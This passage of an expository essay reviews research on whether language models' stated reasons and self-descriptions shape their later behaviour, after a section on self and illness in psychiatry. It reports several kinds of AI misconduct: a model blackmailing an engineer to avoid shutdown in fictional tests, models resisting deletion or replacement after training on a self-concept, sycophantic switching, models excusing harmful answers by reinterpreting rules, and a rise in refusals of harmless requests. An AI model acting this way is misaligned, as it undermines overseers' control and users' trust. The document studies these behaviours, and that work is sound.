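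Even in the best case, only Maria's claim about the present comes true. A claim that she had wanted company all along would still be false, like the shopper's account of her first choice.

### Which feelings belong to the illness

Maria has no trouble recognising her new desire as her own. Some psychiatric patients can't tell whether a feeling is theirs or a symptom, which philosophers call self-illness ambiguity. Ballesteros, Fernández-Castro and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo (2025), in *It Doesn't Feel Like Myself*, quote Louise C., who heard voices and washed her hands repeatedly after her husband of ten years left her. She thought the voices came from a gremlin in her brain, but mental health staff told her they were her own thoughts and part of her personality. Pete Shaughnessy, founder of the campaign group Mad Pride, had the reverse experience. After he was taken to hospital against his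 will, he was told that everything he had felt and loved in the previous six weeks was a delusion.

Realists think there is a boundary between self and illness for patients and doctors to discover. Believing this can be a relief, for instance to a woman with postpartum depression who has been blaming herself for being a bad mother. But the evidence suggests that normal and disordered states lie on a continuum. The philosopher Sophia Jeppsson also warns that the search for a boundary may never end, because a patient who suspects that her last thought was a symptom can suspect that the suspicion is a symptom too. She proposes that patients decide what to identify with, partly by asking what would be good for them. Her critics worry that this would let people say whatever they like about themselves.

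Ballesteros and colleagues agree with Jeppsson that people don't simply discover the boundary between self and illness, but they think that mindshaping limits where people can draw it. Patients take their ideas of illness from their culture, and relatives and therapists accept or challenge patients' stories. For example, a man with depression might call his wish to be alone a symptom, and his mother might remind him that he was happy playing alone as a child.

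People's dispositions also limit what they can change by describing themselves differently. A jealous man can't stop being jealous by declaring that he isn't, though he may be able to train himself out of it. He can still describe his jealousy as possessiveness or as insecurity. Ballesteros and colleagues think that both descriptions could account for it, but that the second gives him more to work with, since he can try to build up his self-esteem outside the relationship. A self-description might therefore guide someone even when the facts allow other descriptions. If the man is wrong about the cause, however, he may gain confidence and stay jealous, and the chapter offers no evidence on how often this kind of redescription succeeds.

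Ballesteros and colleagues concede that a patient may be unable to adopt a description that would help her, because other people reject it or because her condition interferes. They reply that people can contest the norms behind these rejections, and that such resistance has already changed psychiatry. But these changes are slow, and in the meantime a patient will struggle to live by a description that nobody around her accepts.

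## Language models: the effect of earlier answers and stated reasons within a conversation

A language model's context serves some of the functions that memory serves in people. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from everything in the context, including what it has already written. Its weights stay the same throughout the conversation. So if an assistant writes that it chose a hotel for being near the station, that sentence can influence its next recommendation as long as it remains in the context.

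But this means only that the sentence can have an effect. The model might give it hardly any weight, or respond to its tone or the word "station" rather than the reason it gives. Researchers can test this more easily with models than with shoppers, because they can change only the stated reason and run the same conversation a thousand times.

### Reasons written before and after an answer

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. An assistant might note that the user arrives late by train and that the Aster is five minutes' walk from the station, and then recommend the Aster. The reasoning is already in the context when the model produces its recommendation, so it can influence the recommendation. But sometimes the model would have recommended the Aster whatever it had written first. A researcher can test this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the recommendation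 changes.

Suppose instead that the assistant recommends the Aster straight away and mentions the station only when the user asks why. The explanation can't have helped to produce the recommendation, because it came afterwards. The hotel's distance from the station may have helped, since the model computed its answer from the whole list, and in that case the explanation is accurate. But it could also be a plausible story that the model would have given for any hotel near a station. Only a reason given after the answer resembles what the shopper told the interviewer, since reasoning written beforehand is more like thinking aloud.

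However, a reason the assistant gives after one answer could affect its next answer. When the user asks for a second hotel, the assistant's explanation of its first choice is part of the context, and could help produce the second choice even if it wasn't the real reason for the first.

### An invented example

Imagine that a user gives an assistant a list of three hotels in Leeds and asks it to choose one. It picks the Aster, which is at the top. A researcher reruns the conversation with the hotels in other orders, and the assistant picks whichever comes first, so she knows that position decided the choice. (Some older models did behave roughly like this. Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the first items in a list far too often, though the bias varied with the model and the kind of item.)

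The user asks why, and the assistant says it chose the Aster for being near the station. The user then sends a list of hotels in York, in this order:

| Hotel | Walk to the station | The assistant would pick it if |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | 25 minutes | position still decided |
| Aster York, from the same chain | 15 minutes | only its first choice persisted |
| Fern | 3 minutes | its stated reason governed |

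If the researcher deletes the exchange about Leeds before sending the York list, no record of the first choice or the reason remains, and the assistant should pick the Elm. Telling the assistant to ignore the exchange isn't enough. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with information about a user's opinions can't faithfully simulate the decision they would have made without it, unless they can put the question to a copy of themselves that never received the information.

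Picking the Fern once would not prove much, since the assistant might prefer a central hotel in York for other reasons. The researcher should therefore keep the Leeds choice the same and edit only the explanation, to "near the station" in half of the runs and "quiet at night" in the other half. If the assistant's choices in York match the edited explanation, the stated reason has met the first condition for governing conduct.

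Even then, the researcher has to rule out less interesting explanations. The assistant may be copying, favouring any description that shares words with what it wrote. The researcher can check this by describing the Fern as "opposite platform 1", without the word "station". Or the assistant may be trying to please the user, whose thanks for the Leeds recommendation suggested that he cared about stations. A user who says he is driving would remove that motive. Plain consistency is harder to separate from governance, because a model might tend to make each answer fit the last one without using the reason as a standard. To tell the difference, the researcher has to look at what happens after a slip.

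Suppose the assistant picks the Elm and the user says, "I like the look of the Elm, though it's a long way out." An assistant that holds itself to its reason should point out that it recommended the Aster for being central, and suggest the Fern or explain why York is different. An assistant that mainly agrees with users will praise the Elm.

### How one answer tilts the next

The simplest version of the hotel experiment leaves out the reasons and tests whether one answer affects the next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports this test on 22 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to about 73 billion weights. Nineteen were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions, and three were base models without that training.

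The questions concerned 120 things of four kinds: activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each kind, such as whether chess is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. The model's instructions were to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. After the first question, Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer, then asked a different question about the same thing. Every pair of questions appeared in both orders, giving 3,600 ordered pairs. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that one inserted token, so any difference in the second answer must have come from the first answer.

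Armstrong measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". The coupling of two questions is the log-odds of a second "Yes" after a first "Yes", minus the log-odds after a first "No". For example, if the model says that chess is mainly a hobby with probability 60% after a first "Yes" and 50% after a first "No", the log-odds are about 0.41 and 0, so the coupling is 0.41. A negative coupling means that a second "Yes" is less likely after a first "Yes" than after a first "No".

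In 21 of the models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by between 6 and 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it changed by 71 points. That model seems to have been largely repeating itself, since every coupling was positive, meaning that a first "Yes" made a second more likely. But more than half of the couplings were negative in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, so copying the word "Yes" can't be the general explanation. Some negative couplings make sense. For example, someone who calls chess a sport has reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The models also couldn't have been agreeing with the user, who expressed no opinion.

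Armstrong then examined the models' internal state, which each layer adds to as a model processes text. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the state after "No" from the state after "Yes" and called the result a "commitment direction". The term describes a pattern of activity and doesn't imply that the model has committed itself to anything. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. The correlations fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for similarity between the questions themselves.

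Armstrong then looked for the attention heads involved, which are the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. He ranked the heads by how much they seemed to contribute, then transplanted the outputs of the top ten from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation. This reproduced the whole effect in the base models and the smallest instruction-tuned ones. It reproduced only 28% to 40% in the two largest models, which have 70 billion weights or more, so the effect there depends on many more heads. Transplanting the outputs of ten random heads never reproduced more than 10%.

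Later questions' responses to the direction are much less stable than the direction itself. Armstrong pushed the internal state a fixed distance towards "Yes" and recorded which questions then moved towards "No". In the three base models, 0% to 21% of questions did, compared with 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned counterparts and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Changing only the instructions raised the share of Qwen's couplings that were positive from 12%, when it answered as a survey respondent, to 81%, when it answered as a helpful assistant.

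Armstrong largely removed the effect by replacing each state's component along a single direction, shared by all the topics, with an average value. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, whereas doing the same with a random direction left most or all of it. The replacement raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 9% or less in 14 of the instruction-tuned models, but by more than 80% in two others and fifteenfold in Gemma-2-27B, which also lost 23 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

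Most of this damage came from the very first token, which receives a large share of the attention in many models. When Armstrong left that token unmodified, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. But three of the smaller models still changed between 22% and 40% of their answers to questions asked in isolation. The direction evidently also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, so removing it affects more than the model's response to its earlier answer.

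These results show that a model's earlier output can change its answers to different questions, even without an instruction to be consistent. They don't show that a stated reason can do this, because the models gave no reasons and Armstrong wrote the first answers. The dependence on instructions is also some evidence against governance. If "near the station" steered an assistant towards central hotels when it played one role and away from them when it played another, we wouldn't say that it was choosing by nearness.

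### Essays about Putin

An essay gives a model much more of its own output to respond to than a one-word answer does. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the essay experiments on cognitive dissonance for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had it write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, they told it to set the text aside and rate Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. It rated him about 2.2 standard deviations higher after praising him, and about 1.8 lower after criticising him, than after writing about the normal distribution.

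A second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o had a choice. In some conversations the researchers demanded one kind of essay, and in others they said it could choose freely but one kind would be more useful to them. The gap between the ratings after positive and negative essays was 3.2 standard deviations without a choice and 4.2 with one. The researchers had another model grade the essays and found that differences in quality didn't explain this. They concluded that GPT-4o shows a functional counterpart of a human self, but left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

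Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment three times, adding a condition in which the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both conditions. The critics conclude that the model was responding to text in its context, and that the result can be explained without a self or any conflict within it. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they never claimed the model was sentient, and that they have new data that invalidate the critics' evidence.

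The finding about authorship matters for stated reasons because, on McGeer's account, a self-ascription binds only the person who makes it. If a model responds to an essay in much the same way whoever wrote it, the essay is working as information or as a cue to tone, not as a commitment by the model. But the critics repeated only the first experiment, so their data don't explain why the choice mattered.

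In the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, being free to refuse the essay made no significant difference for human participants, so GPT-4o behaved more like a textbook account of dissonance than they did. Another possible explanation for its choice effect is that its training text contains many such accounts, and the researchers gave it the sort of instruction that dissonance experiments typically use.

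*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives some support to the general idea. It compares models' behaviour in classic psychology experiments when the prompt names the experiment and when it doesn't, and reports effects that appear only when the prompt contains the name. It doesn't test whether models can recognise an experiment from its structure alone, which GPT-4o would have had to do.

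Neither side tested stated reasons. The essays were arguments that someone had requested, and the ratings concerned the same man, so a model could produce the whole pattern by keeping to the tone of what came before. (In another dissonance test, Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, report that several models contradicted themselves and offered rationalisations. This is a preliminary study, and explaining away a contradiction after the fact doesn't show that the explanation affects anything later.)

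### Telling a model that it chose something else

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a closer parallel to the Swedish choice-blindness experiments. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot replies, said which reply was better and gave a reason. Wu then told a model that had chosen B something like "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked it to elaborate. In a control condition, the same sentence named the reply the model had actually chosen.

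In one case, the model DeepSeek-V3 defended a choice it had not made, as people do in experiments with switched photographs. It had chosen B for moving the discussion towards practical steps, and had called A unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu told it that it had chosen A, it praised A for being focused and clear, and said that B went off on a tangent. This was unusual. Nine of the models accepted the false statement in 1.5% of cases or fewer, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. These rates can't be compared fairly with people's, because the models' real choices were still in their context, whereas people in these experiments have to rely on memory.

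Wu also removed the models' reasons, leaving only the letter of the chosen reply. Four models then accepted the false statement significantly more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model became harder to mislead, and six detected almost every switch with or without the reasons.

For those four models, a stated reason in the context helped them keep to their choice. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a reason affects what a model does. In Wu's example the reason also comes after the choice, so it could be confabulated. Wu thinks, however, that the models were only matching text, since a paragraph explaining why B is better contains many more signs that the model chose B than a single letter does. Wu did not test whether the content of the reason mattered, which would have required replacing it with a different reason of the same length for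 the same choice. The models also made no new choice that the reason could have guided.

A user's disagreement had a far larger effect. In a third version of the experiment, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but added "I think Response A is much better" and suggested that it reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. Switching may occasionally be sensible, since the other reply might be better. But models that reject a calmly stated mistake about what they chose, then drop the choice as soon as a user disagrees, are not holding themselves to the reasons they gave. They fail the second condition, at least when a user objects.

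Wu also found that models accepted the false statement more readily when their preference was weak. This resembles Velleman's claim that a self-description decides between motives only when they are evenly matched. However, Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human raters' choice, which may be a poor measure of how firmly the model held it.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

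The most encouraging evidence about models' stated reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whether a self-driving car should swerve. The two questions in each pair differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age.

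Each model answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy from seeing the explanation by the largest possible gain, which is one minus the accuracy without the explanation. For example, if predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they would have gained 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%.

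Every model's explanations helped, removing between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors (a gain of 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy). A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than those written by another model, even a stronger one, that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some access to facts about themselves that an outside observer lacks. In Nisbett and Bellows's job applicant study, by contrast, outsiders' guesses were about as good as the readers' own reports.

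Explanations also misled the predictors. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should go straight. Its stated reasons were that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it answered that the car should swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

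A stated reason can predict behaviour without governing it, as with the shopper who has always liked fine knits. A model's weights may produce both its explanation and its later answers. The explanation could hardly have had any influence in this experiment, because each model answered each question once, as a separate task, without seeing its explanation of the related case. The researchers also varied whether the model explained its answer before or after giving it, so the results don't isolate reasons given afterwards.

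The same questions would make a good test of governance if researchers left the first answer and its explanation in the context when asking GPT-5.2 about the second car. If the model now kept the car going straight, the principle might have changed its behaviour, but the model might also be repeating "go straight on". A better second question would be one where the principle still implies an answer but there is no earlier answer to repeat, such as whether a doctor should move a ventilator from one patient to another. The researchers could then replace the principle with a different one that justifies the same first answer, and see whether the advice to the doctor changes.

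### Descriptions that come from outside the conversation

Descriptions of a model in its context can also strongly affect its answers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers had models assign positive and negative words to GPT or to Gemini, Google's rival model. GPT-4o strongly favoured GPT when told its true identity. When told that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini, and in three of four repetitions it gave every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT. Giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a false identity reduced its preference for Gemini to roughly zero but did not reverse it.

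Here the model was given a different description of itself, and its choices changed to match. But the researchers wrote that description, and it concerned the model's identity rather than its reasons. GPT-4o may simply have been complying with the user by playing the part the prompt assigned.

This also matters when an assistant saves notes from one conversation and loads them into another. A saved note adds text to the model's context, whereas training on past conversations changes its weights. If the hotel assistant notes that it recommended the Aster for being near the station, a reason it made up in Leeds could affect its recommendations months later. If the note instead reads "prefers hotels near the station", the assistant's explanation of its own choice has become a supposed fact about the user, who may always travel by car. An assistant that then recommends the Fern would be acting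 on a preference that nobody had. To find out whether a saved reason guides the assistant's choices, a researcher would need to load two versions of the note, one attributing the reason to the assistant and the other to the user, and have the user say that he is driving. If the assistant favours hotels near the station only in the second version, it is following what it takes to be the user's wishes.

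## Language models: training on self-descriptions and reasons

A reason in a model's context stops affecting the model when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it, but the effects of fine-tuning last. Developers can fine-tune a model in either of the two directions that self-regulation takes in people. They can train it to behave in line with a description of it, or to describe how it already behaves. For example, the hotel assistant always picks the first hotel on the list, then says it chose the hotel for being near the station. Developers could train it to choose hotels near the station, or to explain that it picked the first one listed.

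### Telling a model what it is

To test whether a self-description can change a model's behavior, researchers have to keep that behavior out of the training text, since the model might otherwise just copy it. Hao and Ho (2026) did this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* with descriptions of what the word "I" refers to.

When a model uses "I", the word could refer to its weights, the process now running, the series of models it belongs to, its goal or its preferences. This affects when the model would cease to exist. Deleting every copy of the weights would end a model that identifies with its weights, but one that identifies with its goal would continue as long as another system pursued that goal.

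Hao and Ho made five versions of each of five open-weight models, one for each meaning of "I". They fine-tuned each version on 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asks about the model's identity and the model answers. In the dialogues for the weights version, for example, the model explains that it is a particular set of trained numbers and ends when no copy of them exists. They had another AI model check every dialogue to exclude anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention, an action or a value judgement.

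They then tested all the versions, and the original models, in imaginary situations. In one set, a maintainer proposes to end one of the five things permanently and leave the others alone, and the model must approve or decline. In another, engineers are preparing a second copy of the system and can carry over only three of its features, and the model must choose which. In both sets, the choice doesn't affect how well the system does its work. The table shows how much more often each version protected the thing it had learned to identify with than the original models did.

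| What the version identified with | Declined to end it (percentage points) | Put it among the three to keep (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | +54 |
| The running process | +52 | +32 |
| Its model series | +27 | +71 |
| Its goal | +8 | +11 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +26 |

(No one can carry a running process into a new system, so the second column counts its conversation history instead. For the model series, it counts an archive of earlier versions.)

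The training moved the models' resistance from some targets to others, and didn't simply increase it. A general increase would have made the versions decline more often when the maintainer proposed to end one of the other four things, but the rate of declining fell in 14 of the 20 combinations of version and proposal. The version that identified with its model series became 17 to 35 points less likely to protect each of the other things.

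The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. Across models, 72 of 75 separate comparisons went in the direction the self-description implied. But one of the original models, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision in only 9 of 64 runs when the proposal was to replace its weights, and Hao and Ho left the undecided runs out of the rates.

Nothing in the dialogues presents ending as bad, so the reluctance must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the human writing that developers first trained these models on. The self-description seems to have determined what the models were reluctant about. This resembles Velleman's view that people who live up to a self-description are expressing motives they already have.

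A further experiment suggests that the versions' answers followed from their definitions in some detail. In this experiment, the maintainer proposes to shut the system down, delete its weights and give its work to another system. The weights version approved 74% of the time when the other system was an exact duplicate, but only 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model. The original models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. A version that identifies with its weights has no reason to object to being replaced by a duplicate, since the same weights will still exist. The version that identified with its running process would lose that process under either plan, and it rarely approved either.

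Four of the versions identified with something that can exist in several places at once. They approved making a purposeless extra copy of their own system in 42% to 53% of runs, compared with 15% for the original models. They also approved copies of unrelated systems more often, so part of the increase was general permissiveness.

These results meet the first condition for a governing reason better than any of the experiments with people, except that the researchers varied a self-description rather than a reason. They changed only the description, tested new situations, and found effects specific to it. But the models were choosing between options in stories and couldn't act on their choices, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They also didn't test the second condition. They could have done so by telling the weights version that it had just approved the deletion of its weights,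 and checking whether it withdrew the approval or changed its account of what it is.

### Reactions and the beliefs behind them

Most people describe themselves less directly than this, through their reactions to things. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns such reactions also acquires the belief they express. They took the idea from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck proposed that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to, explains and copes with events.

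Wu and colleagues used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. For each belief, they fine-tuned ten models on about 340 short replies to questions such as "What went through your mind?" after an everyday event like a late bus. The events were the same for all six beliefs, and the replies almost never named the belief. The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each situation, one per belief. A model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

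They looked only at kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why something happened or what the person would do next. Before training, each belief accounted for a sixth of the choices on average. Afterwards, the share for the trained belief was 14 to 24 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Training on emotionally neutral replies did not produce this increase. A model trained on one negative belief usually moved further towards that belief than towards the other two, so the models had not only become gloomier or more cheerful. The exception was training on "unlovable", which moved the models more towards "worthless". The clinicians had also confused these two beliefs most often when sorting the replies.

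Wu and colleagues also predicted how the models would behave on unrelated tasks, and two of their predictions held in all five sets of models they tested:

- Models trained as "incapable" answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than those trained as "capable". They knew as much, since both did equally well when this option was unavailable. On questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.
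- Models trained as "worthless" were less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own.

Other predictions failed. Training models as "unlovable" had no clear effect of its own on behaviour, and none of the beliefs changed how far models went along with a majority. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

The "incapable" models resemble Lecky's pupil, who misspelled words because he thought of himself as a poor speller. But it is doubtful that they had learned something about themselves in particular. Their questionnaire answers about Jordan, a stranger the training never mentioned, changed by nearly as much as their answers about themselves. A person can think badly of himself without thinking badly of strangers, so the training may have given the models a general outlook on people, which they applied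 to themselves.

The researchers could also produce much of this without training, by putting the belief in the context. A single sentence, a description of a character or some of the training examples changed the questionnaire answers in all ten models. These prompts reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and model. Both failures concerned "incapable" and "capable" in one model, where only fine-tuning worked. Fine-tuning had one clear advantage, in that its effect persisted outside the role used in training. In training, the models had answered as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, but they kept between 44% and 88% of the change when they were told they were a helpful assistant or given no instructions.

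The way the training text presented the reactions also mattered. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, the change was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when the text reported them as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11 when they were examples on a worksheet. The two other models tested this way showed the same order. By contrast, GPT-4o responded to the essays about Putin in much the same way whoever had written them. But entries in a diary of the model's own thoughts had less effect than Sam's thoughts did, so the effect apparently depended on producing the words as a reply, not on whether they were in the first person.

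### Reasons as well as rules

Neither study trained models on reasons for acting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared training on good conduct alone with training on good conduct and the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's attempts to fix a fault in Claude Sonnet 4, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Averaged over three such tests, it did one of these things in 22% of runs.

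They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar stories in which the assistant refuses to do such things, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses under extra instructions, for example to reason carefully about what an AI should do, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still refused in every story, but now it usually explained its refusal by citing its values. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

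A third set of texts, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, contained no such temptations but worked about as well. Three million tokens of this advice had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of stories. The model learned reasons in conversations about other people's conduct, and its own conduct then changed, roughly as one would expect if the reasons had come to guide it.

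But these comparisons changed more than the reasons. In the last stage of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published account of Claude's values. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this stage, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than without training. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have changed the advice or its tone. To show that the reasons made the difference, the researchers would have to keep the advice the same and replace the reasons with different ones.

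Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to this. They wrote three constitutions, documents that set out a model's character and rules, and trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on each. All three contained the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and cheating on tests. One gave no reason for the rules. Another stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived most of them from a concern for American interests. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

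When asked to explain a choice after this training, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. Khursheed and colleagues then trained all three models to break the rules by rewarding them for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The three ended up giving harmful answers at similar rates, and differed little on other tests of honesty and misconduct. The earlier training had therefore changed the reasons the models gave for their conduct but had little effect on the conduct itself.

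This is limited evidence against the idea that stated reasons govern what models do. American interests are an odd reason not to help someone make a weapon, and a model might follow a better reason more faithfully. The later training also often weakened the preference for America, which would remove the basis of the third model's rules. The reasons should matter most where they imply different answers, such as when a harmful request would benefit the United States, and models with similar scores on general tests could still differ there. Khursheed and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues in which models that had learned the values behind their rules were less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

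In Khursheed's own experiment, excuses became very common. Halfway through the harmful training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without one. By the end, the rates were about equal. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution first reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. gpt-oss-20b did this in 34% of its harmful answers. Like Bulstrode in *Middlemarch*, the models with a constitution reconciled their rules with their conduct by reinterpreting the rules. A model that learns a self-description and is then rewarded for violating it may therefore learn to produce better excuses.

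Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their training method persisted through later reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs and penalises others). But the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, and they don't claim that their method would protect a model from training that rewards cheating.

### Training answers to match the model's own rule

In these studies, other people decided what the model should be like. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) let the model describe itself. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how it handles certain kinds of request, such as those that involve discrimination, and it answered that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes. But when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it complied. Its self-description was much like a confabulation, because it was plausible but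 apparently not based on how the model behaved.

The researchers tried to make such accounts true. In each round, the model stated a rule in answer to the general question and, without seeing that rule, wrote several responses to a particular request. Copies of the model then acted as a jury, each applying a different ethical outlook, and scored how well each response followed the rule. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely and left the rule largely unchanged. Pres and colleagues call this method behaviour training.

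Afterwards, the model fulfilled 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, down from 15%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to making a false self-description true by changing conduct, since the model had generated the rule itself and the rule had been a poor guide to its behaviour. The training also made the model refuse 10% of harmless requests from real users, up from 1%, a tenfold increase that Pres and colleagues call a small shift.

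It is less clear that the rule caused the improvement. The researchers also trained a model in the same way, except that the juries never saw a rule and judged each response by itself. They then had another AI model, Google's Gemini, read the trained models' stated rules and write new requests that each model ought to refuse or fulfil. The model trained without a rule matched Gemini's expectations slightly better than the one whose responses had been scored against its rule. Perhaps the juries mainly rewarded responses they would have approved of without the rule, so that conduct improved and the stated rule changed with it. To test this, a researcher could give the juries a rule that the model had stated about some other kind of request, or an altered version of the right one.

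In another test, Gemini predicted the model's behavior less accurately after reading the model's rules than without them. The rules were vague, so behavior that a jury of Llama models judged to follow them could still be hard for an outsider to predict. Similarly, a shopper who promises to buy "good" stockings can keep her promise with almost any pair.

The juries corrected the model's departures from its rule, which is roughly what the second condition requires of the speaker or other people, but they did so only during training. Afterward, the model had a stronger tendency to refuse certain requests, and the experiment doesn't show that it would object if someone pointed out an inconsistency between a response and its rule.

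### Training explanations to match behaviour

Pres and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse, rewarding rules that fitted the model's existing responses. Gemini used the model's stated rules to predict which requests it would refuse. The model refused 36% of these requests before this explanation training and 92% afterwards, while still fulfilling almost all the requests that the rules allowed.

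Pres and colleagues tested the method more strictly with coins. They fine-tuned a model to produce strings of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. The training data included flips for every coin but stated the bias for only half of them. At first, the model's answers about the other half were worse than naming the average bias for every coin. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips for 40 of these coins. On the remaining ten, its stated biases accounted for 64% of the variation in the flips it produced, up from 24%. A model trained directly on the true biases of all the other coins did no better (62%). So the training had taught the model something general about describing itself.

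A model can also satisfy this kind of training with vague rules. When the researchers rewarded only consistency, models tended to settle on a rule such as "be safe", which no response clearly breaks, for every situation. The researchers needed more specific questions, extra rewards and the disagreeing jurors to prevent this. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so rarely that there was little evidence of whether its rules about refusing were right.

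Rules of this kind describe general habits, whereas the shopper's reason was about one choice. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to identify what influenced a particular answer. They measured influence by blanking out one word of a text at a time and recording how far the probability of the model's answer fell. If a model judged "I hate waking up early" to be negative, for example, the most influential word would probably be "hate". They trained the model to explain its answer by naming that word, blanking it out, or replacing it with a word that would reverse the answer.

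An explanation counted as faithful if following it changed the model's answer. For the larger of the two models tested, the share of faithful explanations on a collection of tweets rose from 14% to 26% for naming the word, and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Training on correct answers to the tweets, without explanations, did not produce a similar gain. Models that learned to explain themselves in one style also improved in the others, which suggests they learned more than a format.

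Most explanations still failed the test, partly because there is often no single word that decides an answer. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues built for training on the tweets passed only 30% to 44% of the time. In a few settings the training made explanations worse, such as when the larger model had to replace a word in a sentence pair to change its verdict on whether one sentence followed from the other.

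Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, took the opposite approach and added words to questions. One of their example questions states that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and asks why. If the researchers write that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might switch its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". Since nothing else has changed, the word must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

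Ordinary fine-tuning first taught two models to predict whether an added phrase would change their answer. The models became quite good at this, but they still didn't mention the phrases that changed their answers when they explained them. Stroke patients who deny that an arm is paralysed, yet avoid tasks that need it, show a similar gap between the information they can use and what they report.

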